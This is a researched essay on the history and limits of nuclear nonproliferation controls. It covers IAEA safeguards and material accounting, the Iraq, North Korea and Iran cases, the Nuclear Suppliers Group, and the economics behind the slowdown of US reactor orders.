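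Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early, because the early stages remove most of the unwanted atoms. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are useful for a bomb and 993 are unwanted. About 150 of the unwanted atoms remain at 4.5% enrichment, fewer than five at 60%, and fewer than one at 90%. Enriching uranium to 4.5% for reactor fuel takes roughly 70% of the work needed for bomb material, and enriching it to 60% takes about 99%.

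Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but it forms in any reactor that burns uranium, when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. It makes up about 1% of a power station's spent fuel, whose intense radiation protects it from theft. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium. Some countries put the extracted plutonium into new reactor fuel, but it can also be used in a bomb.

A bomb-maker also needs a design, explosives and skilled engineers, but these proved easier to get. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk magazine that knowledge of how to build a bomb quickly escaped secrecy, and that even countries of modest means could build one with enough dedication. Fissile material became the main point of control because the knowledge could not be contained.

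### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first American proposal went much further than inspection. In March 1946 a group of advisers to the US government concluded that inspectors could never keep up with rival national programmes, and that an international body should run the dangerous activities instead. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this proposal to the United Nations in June. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to reactors, and license the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that cheated.

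The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with a ban and the destruction of American bombs before the controls. It also refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Robichaud cites the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko, who later recalled being certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, when American intelligence still thought 1953 was the most likely date.

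President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Governments would give some of their uranium and plutonium to a new agency, which would use it for power generation, farming and medicine. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author describe the programme that followed as a grand bargain, in which countries accepted oversight in return for peaceful nuclear technology. The programme was also a Cold War strategy, since it tied those countries to American technology.

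Civilian nuclear aid helped some recipient countries toward the bomb. American help sped up plans for enrichment and reprocessing plants in many countries. Canada supplied India with a reactor that used American heavy water, and India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. India then used it to make plutonium for the device it exploded in 1974, which it called a peaceful nuclear explosive.

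The IAEA opened in 1957 with two tasks, to promote nuclear energy and to check that states did not use its assistance for military purposes. These tasks conflict, and governments still argue about the balance between them. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that the agency spends most of its regular budget on safeguards at the expense of its promotional work. Safeguards take the largest share, roughly €160 million a year, but less than half of that budget.

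At first the agency inspected only the plants and materials that a supplier or the owner had placed under its supervision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, changed this. States that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised not to help others get one and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire one and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and could claim other members' help with it.

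Each member without nuclear weapons also signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a 1971 model. The agreement covers all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities, including material in plants that the state built without foreign help. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* points out that, because the treaty requires these safeguards, a state that breaks its agreement also breaks the treaty.

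The bargain lets members enrich uranium and extract plutonium as long as they declare it and let inspectors in. A member could therefore stockpile bomb-usable fuel, call it peaceful, and come within weeks of an arsenal. *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* (Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard, 2004) recounts that State Department planners privately warned their superiors about this weakness at the time of the treaty, but that their superiors set the advice aside.

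France, China, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until the 1990s, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Several of these eight countries had weapons programmes.

### How inspection works

The routine for a state with a comprehensive agreement has five parts:

1. The state declares its plants and materials. It sends the IAEA the design of each plant, and inspectors visit to check that the building matches the drawings.
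2. The operator divides the plant into zones and records all nuclear material that enters or leaves each one. The state passes these accounts to the IAEA.
3. Inspectors visit, count items, weigh containers and take samples for laboratory analysis. They pick items at random, so an operator cannot prepare a few good ones for them.
4. Between visits, cameras record what happens, and seals show whether anybody has opened a container. Inspectors who find a seal intact do not have to measure the contents again.
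5. Each year the IAEA decides what it can conclude about each state.

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the IAEA's figures for 2025. Inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, collected nearly 1,000 samples, checked more than 24,000 seals and kept nearly 1,400 cameras running. The agency also bought over 2,800 commercial satellite images. In 2024, according to the IAEA, the field work covered more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. That comes to an average of between two and three verifications per site a year, though inspectors visit a plant that handles separated plutonium far more often than a small research reactor.

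No inspection system can detect every missing gram, so the IAEA set targets. It measures material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount a state would need for a first bomb, including manufacturing losses. It also sets a detection time, the longest that should pass between a diversion and its discovery. The first two rows below show the figures for the most dangerous materials, taken from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Unsafeguardable*.

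| Material | Significant quantity | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The deadlines are based on the time a state would need to turn each material into a bomb. Critics think the quantities are too large. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer can use less. The targets also apply to each accounting zone separately, so a state could in principle take a few kilograms from each of several zones and collect more than enough for a bomb without reaching the target in any of them.

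### Counting fuel assemblies and measuring plutonium

The accounts for each zone rest on one subtraction:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the operator has lost and diverted nothing, and all the measurements are perfect, the answer is zero.

Measurements at a power station are nearly perfect because the fuel comes in assemblies, bundles of metal rods about four metres long, which inspectors can count. Suppose a reactor holds 193 assemblies and its storage pool another 600, for a total of 793. If 64 new assemblies arrive during the year and none leave, there should be 857 at the end. Inspectors would notice at once if two were missing. Two spent assemblies contain about one bomb's worth of plutonium, at around 4.5 kg each. A state could put dummies in the pool, so inspectors also look for the blue glow that spent fuel gives off under water. Moving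 a real assembly takes a crane and a heavily shielded cask, and cameras would record it.

In a reprocessing plant, plutonium flows through tanks and pipes as a solution and comes out as powder, so it cannot be counted item by item. Some sticks to the equipment, and some leaves with the waste. Operators have to estimate the amount from volumes and concentrations, and each estimate has some error.

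Japan's plant at Rokkasho has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If that fuel is 0.9% plutonium, the plant would extract 7,200 kg a year, or 900 "significant quantities" of 8 kg each. The IAEA's benchmark for the error in such a plant's plutonium accounts is about 1% of the plutonium that passes through, which at Rokkasho would be 72 kg a year, enough for nine bombs. Even if nobody took anything, the accounts for a year could easily show 50 kg missing or 50 kg too much.

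Inspectors therefore need a threshold below which they raise no alarm. If they accept a false alarm one year in twenty, and errors follow a bell curve, the threshold has to be 1.645 times the error, or 118 kg. If they also want a 95% chance of noticing a real diversion, the amount taken has to exceed the threshold by another 118 kg. The smallest diversion they could reliably detect from the annual accounts would be about 237 kg, or some 30 bombs' worth. To detect 8 kg with the same confidence, they would need an error of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the year's plutonium.

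More frequent accounting would make smaller diversions detectable. With a monthly balance, 600 kg would pass through in each period, the error would be 6 kg, and the smallest reliably detectable diversion would be about 20 kg. That is still more than two bombs' worth, and the operator would have to stop and clean out the plant every month or find a way to measure its contents while it was running. A state could also stay under the threshold by taking a little each month.

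Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this case in a 1990 paper, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls the paper seminal and says it set out the technical and political obstacles the IAEA faced at such plants. Others disagreed, including J. E. Lovett, whose article *International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective* appeared in an American Physical Society newsletter the same year.

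The best reply to Miller is that accounting is only one layer of safeguards. To use 20 kg of plutonium, a state must also get it out of the building past cameras, radiation detectors and inspectors, who at a large plant may be there round the clock. But nobody can put a percentage on how well those layers work, so nobody can show how much of the accounting gap they close. New technology does not always close the gap either. A 1990 IAEA Bulletin article warned that automation and remote handling, which protect workers from radiation, might make the material harder for inspectors to reach.

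Real plants have had this problem. In 2003 Japanese officials reported that their older plant at Tokai had produced 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than they had calculated from the fuel that went in. They later attributed most of the shortfall to waste and radioactive decay, and there is no sign that anyone took the material. But the shortfall was enough for 25 bombs, and officials took months to explain it, well beyond the one-month deadline.

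Large reprocessing plants are rare, and Japan is the only state without nuclear weapons that has built one. Enrichment plants also handle material in bulk, but their uranium would normally need more enrichment before use in a bomb. The safeguards system's weak point therefore affects few states, partly because suppliers restricted exports of the technology.

### Iraq and what it had not declared

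Iraq joined the NPT and signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order, but Iraq was working on uranium enrichment for a bomb in other buildings there and at other sites. UN inspectors uncovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed it.

The accounts were correct but incomplete. Under the rules of the time, the IAEA checked what states declared, and in practice it had little means of looking for anything else. In the 1990s it learned that Romania and North Korea had also secretly extracted plutonium.

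Iraq's declared material was not entirely safe either. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the government started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded research reactor fuel, planning to do it between inspections. The Gulf War interrupted the work. If it had continued, inspectors might have discovered the diversion only after the uranium was already being made into a bomb.

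In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each state may choose to sign. A state that signs must also report on activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit the sites, often at a day's notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium, which are hard to remove completely from a secret plant.

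Where the protocol is in force, the IAEA can try to establish that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, including any it might have hidden. The agency calls this the broader conclusion. The EU (2026) told the agency's board in June that inspectors had reached it for 75 states for 2025 and were still working towards it for another 63. For most other states, the IAEA says only that declared material has stayed in peaceful use, which it could also have said about Iraq in 1990, despite that country's secret weapons programme.

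The IAEA cannot draw any safeguards conclusion for a few states. These states have little or no nuclear material and signed safeguards agreements with lighter requirements. The IAEA's board decided to tighten those requirements more than twenty years ago, but these states have never updated their agreements. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* puts their number at 15. None is likely to build a bomb, but a state that intended to cheat might find such an agreement useful.

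### North Korea: detection without a remedy

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. Within months, samples from its Yongbyon site showed that it had separated plutonium several times and had probably made more than it admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, a seldom-used power to visit places a state has not declared, at two sites it suspected of holding waste from this work.

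North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council. In 1994, the United States negotiated a deal that froze the Yongbyon reactor, and inspectors monitored the freeze. The deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors have had no access since 2009.

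Inspections worked as intended in North Korea, where measurements exposed a false declaration more than thirteen years before the country's first nuclear test. Other governments had time to act and tried both sanctions and negotiation, but North Korea outlasted both. A member can also legally leave the treaty on three months' notice, so it can acquire peaceful nuclear technology before withdrawing.

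### Iran and the loss of access

According to the IAEA (2025), Iran ran an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. In 2002 an exile group revealed its enrichment site at Natanz, which inspectors had not found. Iran then applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily until 2006, when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. A 2015 agreement with six powers capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% and brought in much closer inspection. The United States left that agreement in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol and stopped giving early notice of new plants. In April it began enriching to 60%, a level with few civilian uses.

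Inspectors kept measuring the stockpile. The agency estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. Shafaq News, citing the agency through Reuters, also reports that the stockpile would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. No other member without nuclear weapons has ever enriched uranium to that level.

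On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in "non-compliance" because it had not explained traces of nuclear activity at undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined in on 22 June, and the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law.

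The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the board, describes failed attempts to restore access. Iran and the agency agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled them in November, when the board passed another resolution. In February 2026 Iran wrote that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. Since then inspectors have seen only the Bushehr power station, whose three units count as three of Iran's 22 declared facilities.

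In June, an interim accord between the United States and Iran raised hopes for inspections. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran said visits would come only after a final deal. No visits have taken place. On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described this as the first such referral in 20 years.

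The referral came fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance. The agency's statute requires the board to report non-compliance, but the board had repeatedly delayed doing so to give Iran time, according to *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a UK government statement on behalf of the four Western powers that proposed the referral. Vague rules make such delays easier. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* explains that neither the treaty nor the safeguards agreements contain the term "non-compliance", and that the board has never agreed on a definition.

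In mid-November 2026 the agency told its members that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether the plant held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to those tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. The detection deadline for that uranium is one month, but inspectors have not seen it for 17 months.

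*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board's meeting on 19 November and said that no technical reason prevented inspections. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible confused the victim with the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (PressTV, 2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster. Iran's legal position is weak because its agreement contains no clause allowing it to suspend inspections. Its complaint has some basis, though, because Israel, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, bombed plants that the IAEA was inspecting, and the IAEA's members have long held that such attacks are illegal.

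Before the bombing of Iran's nuclear plants, inspectors reported the country's stock of enriched uranium to within a few kilograms. The bombing damaged the plants and also ended that reporting. A government that fears attack may now hesitate to tell inspectors where its plants are.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

Defenders of the system point out that fewer states acquired nuclear weapons than forecasters had warned. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. After India's test, the Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries that might follow. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs in 1989.

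Forecasts of how many countries would build nuclear weapons are a poor measure of what safeguards achieved, because they assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country with the ability had yet resisted the temptation. Robichaud thinks this assumption was wrong and that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against the bomb. If so, comparing Kennedy's forecast of 25 nuclear-armed countries with today's nine gives inspectors credit for restraint that had other causes.

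Some of the restraint came from alliances. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions among its own allies. Pressure also contributed, as when the UN authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud gives perhaps the most weight to a norm that grew out of the horror of Hiroshima, which made the bomb seem less like a mark of status and more like something a decent country does without.

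The timing also counts against inspection as the main cause. Sweden, Canada and Australia were among the first countries to consider or pursue the bomb, and they turned away from it before comprehensive safeguards had much effect. Robichaud compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence. Inspectors had little power to look for hidden plants until the 1990s, and by then most of the countries that had considered a bomb had given up the idea.

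No country is known to have built a bomb from material it diverted from a power reactor under safeguards. Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea made their bomb material in plants outside inspection. This may only mean that power reactors are an awkward source, since an operator who wants good bomb plutonium has to shut the reactor down and change the fuel unusually often. But safeguards helped to make them awkward, because a state that wants a bomb in secret has to build a second set of plants that inspectors never see. Those plants are expensive, and foreign intelligence agencies may detect them.

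Inspection also helps countries that do not want the bomb to remain without it, since a government may be content to forgo it only while it trusts its neighbours to do the same. Argentina and Brazil, which both had secret programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's plants, and neither built a bomb. They had already made the political decision not to, and inspection made that decision easier to keep. Across the whole record, safeguards seem to have helped sustain restraint that mostly had other causes.

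### The five questions applied to nuclear power

Governments were the main worry. They have territory, leaders and trade to lose, so threats can influence them. Terrorists were a lesser concern, and IAEA safeguards do little about them directly. Each state is responsible for guarding its own nuclear material against theft.

International rules restricted electricity generation very little. A utility could build as many reactors as it liked, provided that its government declared them and admitted inspectors. The rules restricted what states did with nuclear material and, increasingly, who could buy enrichment and reprocessing technology.

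The fissile-material chokepoint has lasted for eighty years, far longer than those in biology or cryptography, because no one has found a way to make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Safeguards are strongest at power stations and weakest at undeclared plants and plants that handle material in bulk. They also depend on the state's consent. Inspectors can report publicly that a state has shut them out, as they have with Iran, but they can't force their way in.

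Almost everyone with influence over nuclear power wanted it to continue. Utilities, reactor builders and energy ministries wanted electricity, suppliers wanted exports, and the countries that gave up the bomb had been promised peaceful nuclear technology in exchange. A halt would have broken that promise and removed a main reason for accepting inspectors. Nuclear power later slowed down, but mostly for reasons other than the fear of bombs.

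Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than officials once feared, though it is uncertain how much credit inspectors deserve for that. They caught North Korea early, but they missed Iraq's hidden programme altogether and lost track of Iran's uranium after measuring it almost to the kilogram. Safeguards cost roughly €160 million a year, which is little for an industry in which a single large reactor costs billions. But the bargain behind them also spread nuclear knowledge and equipment, some of which contributed to India's bomb. The states that already had weapons bore the least burden because safeguards did not limit their arsenals, and the United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 warheads between them when the Cold War ended.

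## Nuclear fuel technology withheld, and why nuclear power slowed

Enrichment and reprocessing plants can make bomb material and are harder to inspect than reactors. From the mid-1970s, nuclear exporters sold reactors to most buyers that accepted safeguards but tried to keep enrichment and reprocessing from spreading. The United States also stopped its own companies from reprocessing. Over the same period, American orders for new reactors collapsed, and the growth of nuclear power later slowed worldwide.

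### India's test and the suppliers' rules

India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974 prompted the new rules. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. CIRUS produced only 40 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 for a large power reactor. A reactor like CIRUS makes roughly a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so if it ran 70% of the time, it made about 10 kg a year. That is slightly more than the 8 kg the IAEA assumes a first bomb requires. India extracted the plutonium in a plant it had built in the 1960s. About 75 scientists and engineers developed the device, according to Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion*.

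The United States had also been a careless supplier. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) records that Kissinger, then US secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards on the heavy water had been "lousy" too. India could also claim to have kept its promise, because it had insisted for years that it could use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions, as other National Security Archive papers show.

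The Non-Proliferation Treaty required safeguards on exported nuclear equipment but did not cover technology. It also let members sell a reprocessing plant to any buyer that accepted inspections. A committee of exporters had drawn up a list of goods that needed safeguards. France, a major seller, had refused to sign the treaty and did not belong to the committee, so American officials feared that other exporters would ignore the list if France undercut them.

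Kissinger did not want the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote", and chose a small, discreet meeting of the main exporters over a large public conference. French diplomats worried that the group might look like a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and agreed to take part after he promised that it would decide only by consensus. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union's, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Because decisions required consensus, the rules could be no stricter than the most reluctant member would accept.

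The members agreed on guidelines in 1975, and the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978) made them public. The main rules were:

- The buyer's government must formally rule out using the goods for any nuclear explosive device, which removed India's excuse.
- Safeguards must cover the goods. If a supplier sells an enrichment or reprocessing plant, they must also cover any plant of the same type that the buyer builds itself within an agreed period.
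- Suppliers should "exercise restraint" in selling these plants and bomb-usable material, and should encourage buyers to share a multinational plant instead of owning one.
- A buyer of enrichment technology must agree not to enrich uranium beyond 20% without the supplier's consent.

The 20% limit leaves less margin than it seems to, because a plant that has enriched uranium to 20% has already done roughly nine-tenths of the work needed for bomb material.

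The guidelines are voluntary. George Vest, a State Department official who helped found the group, wrote that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not prevent a country from developing its own weapons capability. The group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about what to do next, and resumed only after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes how members then added a list of dual-use goods, and later replaced "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology with specific criteria. The group's 48 members now expect a buyer of this technology to have the Additional Protocol in force, or a safeguards agreement combined with regional accounting and controls. In 2008 the group exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, from the rule that a buyer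 must accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

Direct American pressure probably stopped more sales than the guidelines did. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States persuaded France not to deliver reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea, pressed Taiwan not to develop one, and helped stop a German sale to Brazil. Pakistan enriched uranium instead, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on the United States for their defence, had more to lose by defying it, and neither built a bomb.

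### The American turn against reprocessing

In the early years of nuclear power, engineers expected uranium to run short. They planned to extract plutonium from spent fuel and use it in breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they burn. The US government began encouraging private companies to reprocess fuel in 1956. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008) describes their three plants. The one at West Valley, New York, ran from 1966 to 1972, closed for upgrades and never reopened because it could not meet stricter regulations. General Electric gave up on reprocessing at Morris, Illinois, before its plant there had processed any fuel, and used the plant to store spent fuel. Allied-General began building a much larger plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, in 1970.

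The misuse argument was that if reprocessing became a normal business, many countries would legally hold separated plutonium that they could turn into bombs within weeks. The United States could hardly ask South Korea or Brazil to forgo a reprocessing plant while American companies profited from one.

In *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, Ford (1976) weighed the energy plutonium could supply against this danger. He announced on 28 October, five days before the presidential election, that reprocessing should not go ahead unless there was good reason to think the world could overcome the risk. The accompanying fact sheet, held by the Ford Library, put preventing the spread of weapons above economic interests and encouraged countries to use more nuclear power even without reprocessing. This was realistic because reactors can run on fresh uranium. An American policy paper published by the State Department's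 Office of the Historian called reprocessing "useful but not crucial" to nuclear power for at least the next 10 to 20 years.

After Ford lost the election, Carter went further. In *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (1977), Carter called the benefits of nuclear power "very real and practical" but put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely and refused federal money and encouragement for Barnwell. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors and fuel plants, then ended most of its proceedings on plutonium fuel.

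President Reagan lifted the ban on 8 October 1981. A week later the Allied Corporation, one of Barnwell's owners, told the energy secretary that it was stopping the project because reprocessing was commercially impracticable. Two of the three plants had failed before any president restricted reprocessing, and fresh uranium became cheaper as utilities cancelled reactors. Supporters of reprocessing can still fairly say that Carter delayed the company by four years and showed investors that a president could end their business with a speech. No company has opened a commercial reprocessing plant in the United States in the 45 years since Reagan lifted the ban. *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (Larson and Holt, 2025) notes that a congressional committee recently called for commercial reprocessing by 2033. The Energy Communities Alliance, in its summary of the study, says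 that reprocessing may not be cost-effective compared with storing and disposing of the fuel.

Fear of misuse therefore halted a peaceful industry in the United States, but that industry was already struggling and reactor owners could do without it. The decision is weak evidence that a government would halt a profitable technology for the same reason.

### France, Britain and Japan

Carter hoped that other countries would follow the American example. Senator McClure of Idaho objected in *United States nuclear power isolationism* that the United States was isolating itself while countries such as West Germany and Japan were basing their future on nuclear power. He was largely right about the countries that had already invested in reprocessing. The engineer David Rossin, a critic of Carter's policy, wrote in an account published by PBS that France, Britain and Japan carried on with it.

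France still reprocesses fuel on a large scale. Britain opened a big new plant in 1994 and closed it in 2018, after foreign customers stopped placing new orders. Japan has postponed the completion of its Rokkasho reprocessing plant more than two dozen times, but it owns about 45 tonnes of plutonium, most of it separated and stored in Britain and France. That is enough for more than 5,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure. There is no sign that Japan has diverted any, but this is the sort of stockpile Ford and Carter wanted to prevent. French governments became more cautious about selling reprocessing plants abroad, so the American campaign had more effect on exports than on reprocessing within other industrial countries.

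### Consent rights, South Korea and Saudi Arabia

A 1978 law gave the United States a more lasting way to control the fuel cycle. A country that wants American reactors or fuel must sign a "123 agreement", named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Davenport (2025) explains in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* that the country must accept comprehensive safeguards and get American consent before it enriches or reprocesses the material supplied. The consent requirement also covers material made with American technology, so it can apply to spent fuel for decades after the reactor was sold. If the buyer uses the goods for a bomb, the United States can demand them back, though Davenport doubts that it could easily enforce the demand or recover them in time.

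South Korea gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 1972 agreement with the United States and has been trying to get them back. Its government says reprocessing would help manage the country's waste and enrichment would let it supply fuel with the reactors it exports. When the two countries renewed the agreement in 2015, South Korea asked for consent in advance. The new agreement instead created a joint commission to study the options and capped any enrichment the commission might approve at 20%. American officials hesitated because the same plants could make material for a bomb, and South Koreans openly debate whether they need one against North Korea.

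In November 2025 the White House said it supported a process leading to both activities. By then, according to Korea Daily's *South Korea seeks new nuclear deal with U.S*, South Korea wanted the same rights as Japan, which received long-term U.S. consent in the 1980s. Working-level talks resumed in June 2026.

On 22 July 2026, before those talks had produced anything, the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that might allow enrichment there. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explains that enrichment, up to 20%, would depend on a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promised "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation" and wide access for American companies. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi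 Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) disputes the claim about standards. Saudi Arabia has not adopted the Additional Protocol, and the substitute inspections seem to cover only sites where the two countries work together. Saudi officials have also said that their country would get a nuclear bomb if Iran did.

A 2026 Korea Times editorial, *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights*, compared the two countries' treatment. South Korea has a good case because its Additional Protocol has been in force since 2004. But Kim's *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case* warns that the Saudi agreement could make things harder for South Korea, because it has alarmed members of Congress about enrichment in general. The suppliers' criteria are another difficulty, since the United States would struggle to justify transferring enrichment technology to a country without the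 Additional Protocol under guidelines it helped to write.

The day after the signing, President Trump said that Saudi Arabia must first establish relations with Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition. Congress received the agreement in August and has 90 days in session to review it. It can take effect without a vote unless both houses reject it (Lee, Kim and Madhani, 2026, *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress*). On 3 December, AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, expected it to take effect later that month.

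An American government can relax its consent rights to win a contract or please an ally, and it has less leverage when buyers can go to Russia or China instead. The 1970s policy paper already warned that American leverage was declining as other suppliers appeared.

### When reactor orders collapsed

American utilities ordered about 250 power reactors between the 1950s and 1978 and eventually cancelled nearly half of them, including every one ordered after 1973. Orders peaked at 41 in 1973. Utilities ordered only about a dozen reactors from 1975 to 1978, then none for some thirty years.

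Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Ford and Carter acted on reprocessing in 1976 and 1977, and before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The timing rules out both of these popular explanations for the fall in orders, though they may have contributed to later cancellations.

Worldwide nuclear capacity more than doubled in the first full decade of the suppliers' guidelines, from about 135 gigawatts in 1980 to 320 in 1990. Many of those reactors were ordered before the guidelines existed, so the boom is weaker evidence of the guidelines' effect than it looks. Growth then slowed sharply. Capacity was about 350 gigawatts in 2000 and about 375 in both 2010 and 2024. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%.

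### Demand, interest and construction costs

American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year until 1973, a rate that doubles demand every ten years. After the oil crisis it grew by about 2.5% a year, which doubles demand every 28 years. Utilities had ordered reactors to meet growth that did not happen, and they cancelled many coal plants as well as reactors.

Interest rates rose at the same time. The National Academies' *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006) attributes many cancellations, some at an advanced stage of construction, to soaring interest rates and slackening demand. High rates hurt nuclear plants more than most because nearly all their cost comes before they sell any electricity. If a utility spends its construction budget evenly over six years and financing costs 7% a year, interest adds about 23% to the bill by opening day. Over twelve years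 at 12%, interest adds about 113%.

Reactors also cost far more to build than utilities had expected. American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates, even without interest. Regulation was part of the reason. A court ruled in 1971 that the government had to assess the environmental effects of each plant, and regulators kept adding safety requirements, some of which forced builders to redo finished work. The industry blamed the regulators, while its critics answered that companies had scaled up reactors too fast and that the rules dealt with faults engineers were still discovering. Both probably contributed, but it is hard to tell how much each added to the cost.

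France shows that other choices were possible. It committed to nuclear power after the oil crisis, and a single state-owned utility built more than fifty reactors to a few standard designs. Those reactors came to supply about three-quarters of the country's electricity. Fear of nuclear weapons was no weaker there, but the utility could borrow with state backing and did not have to handle dozens of competing designs.

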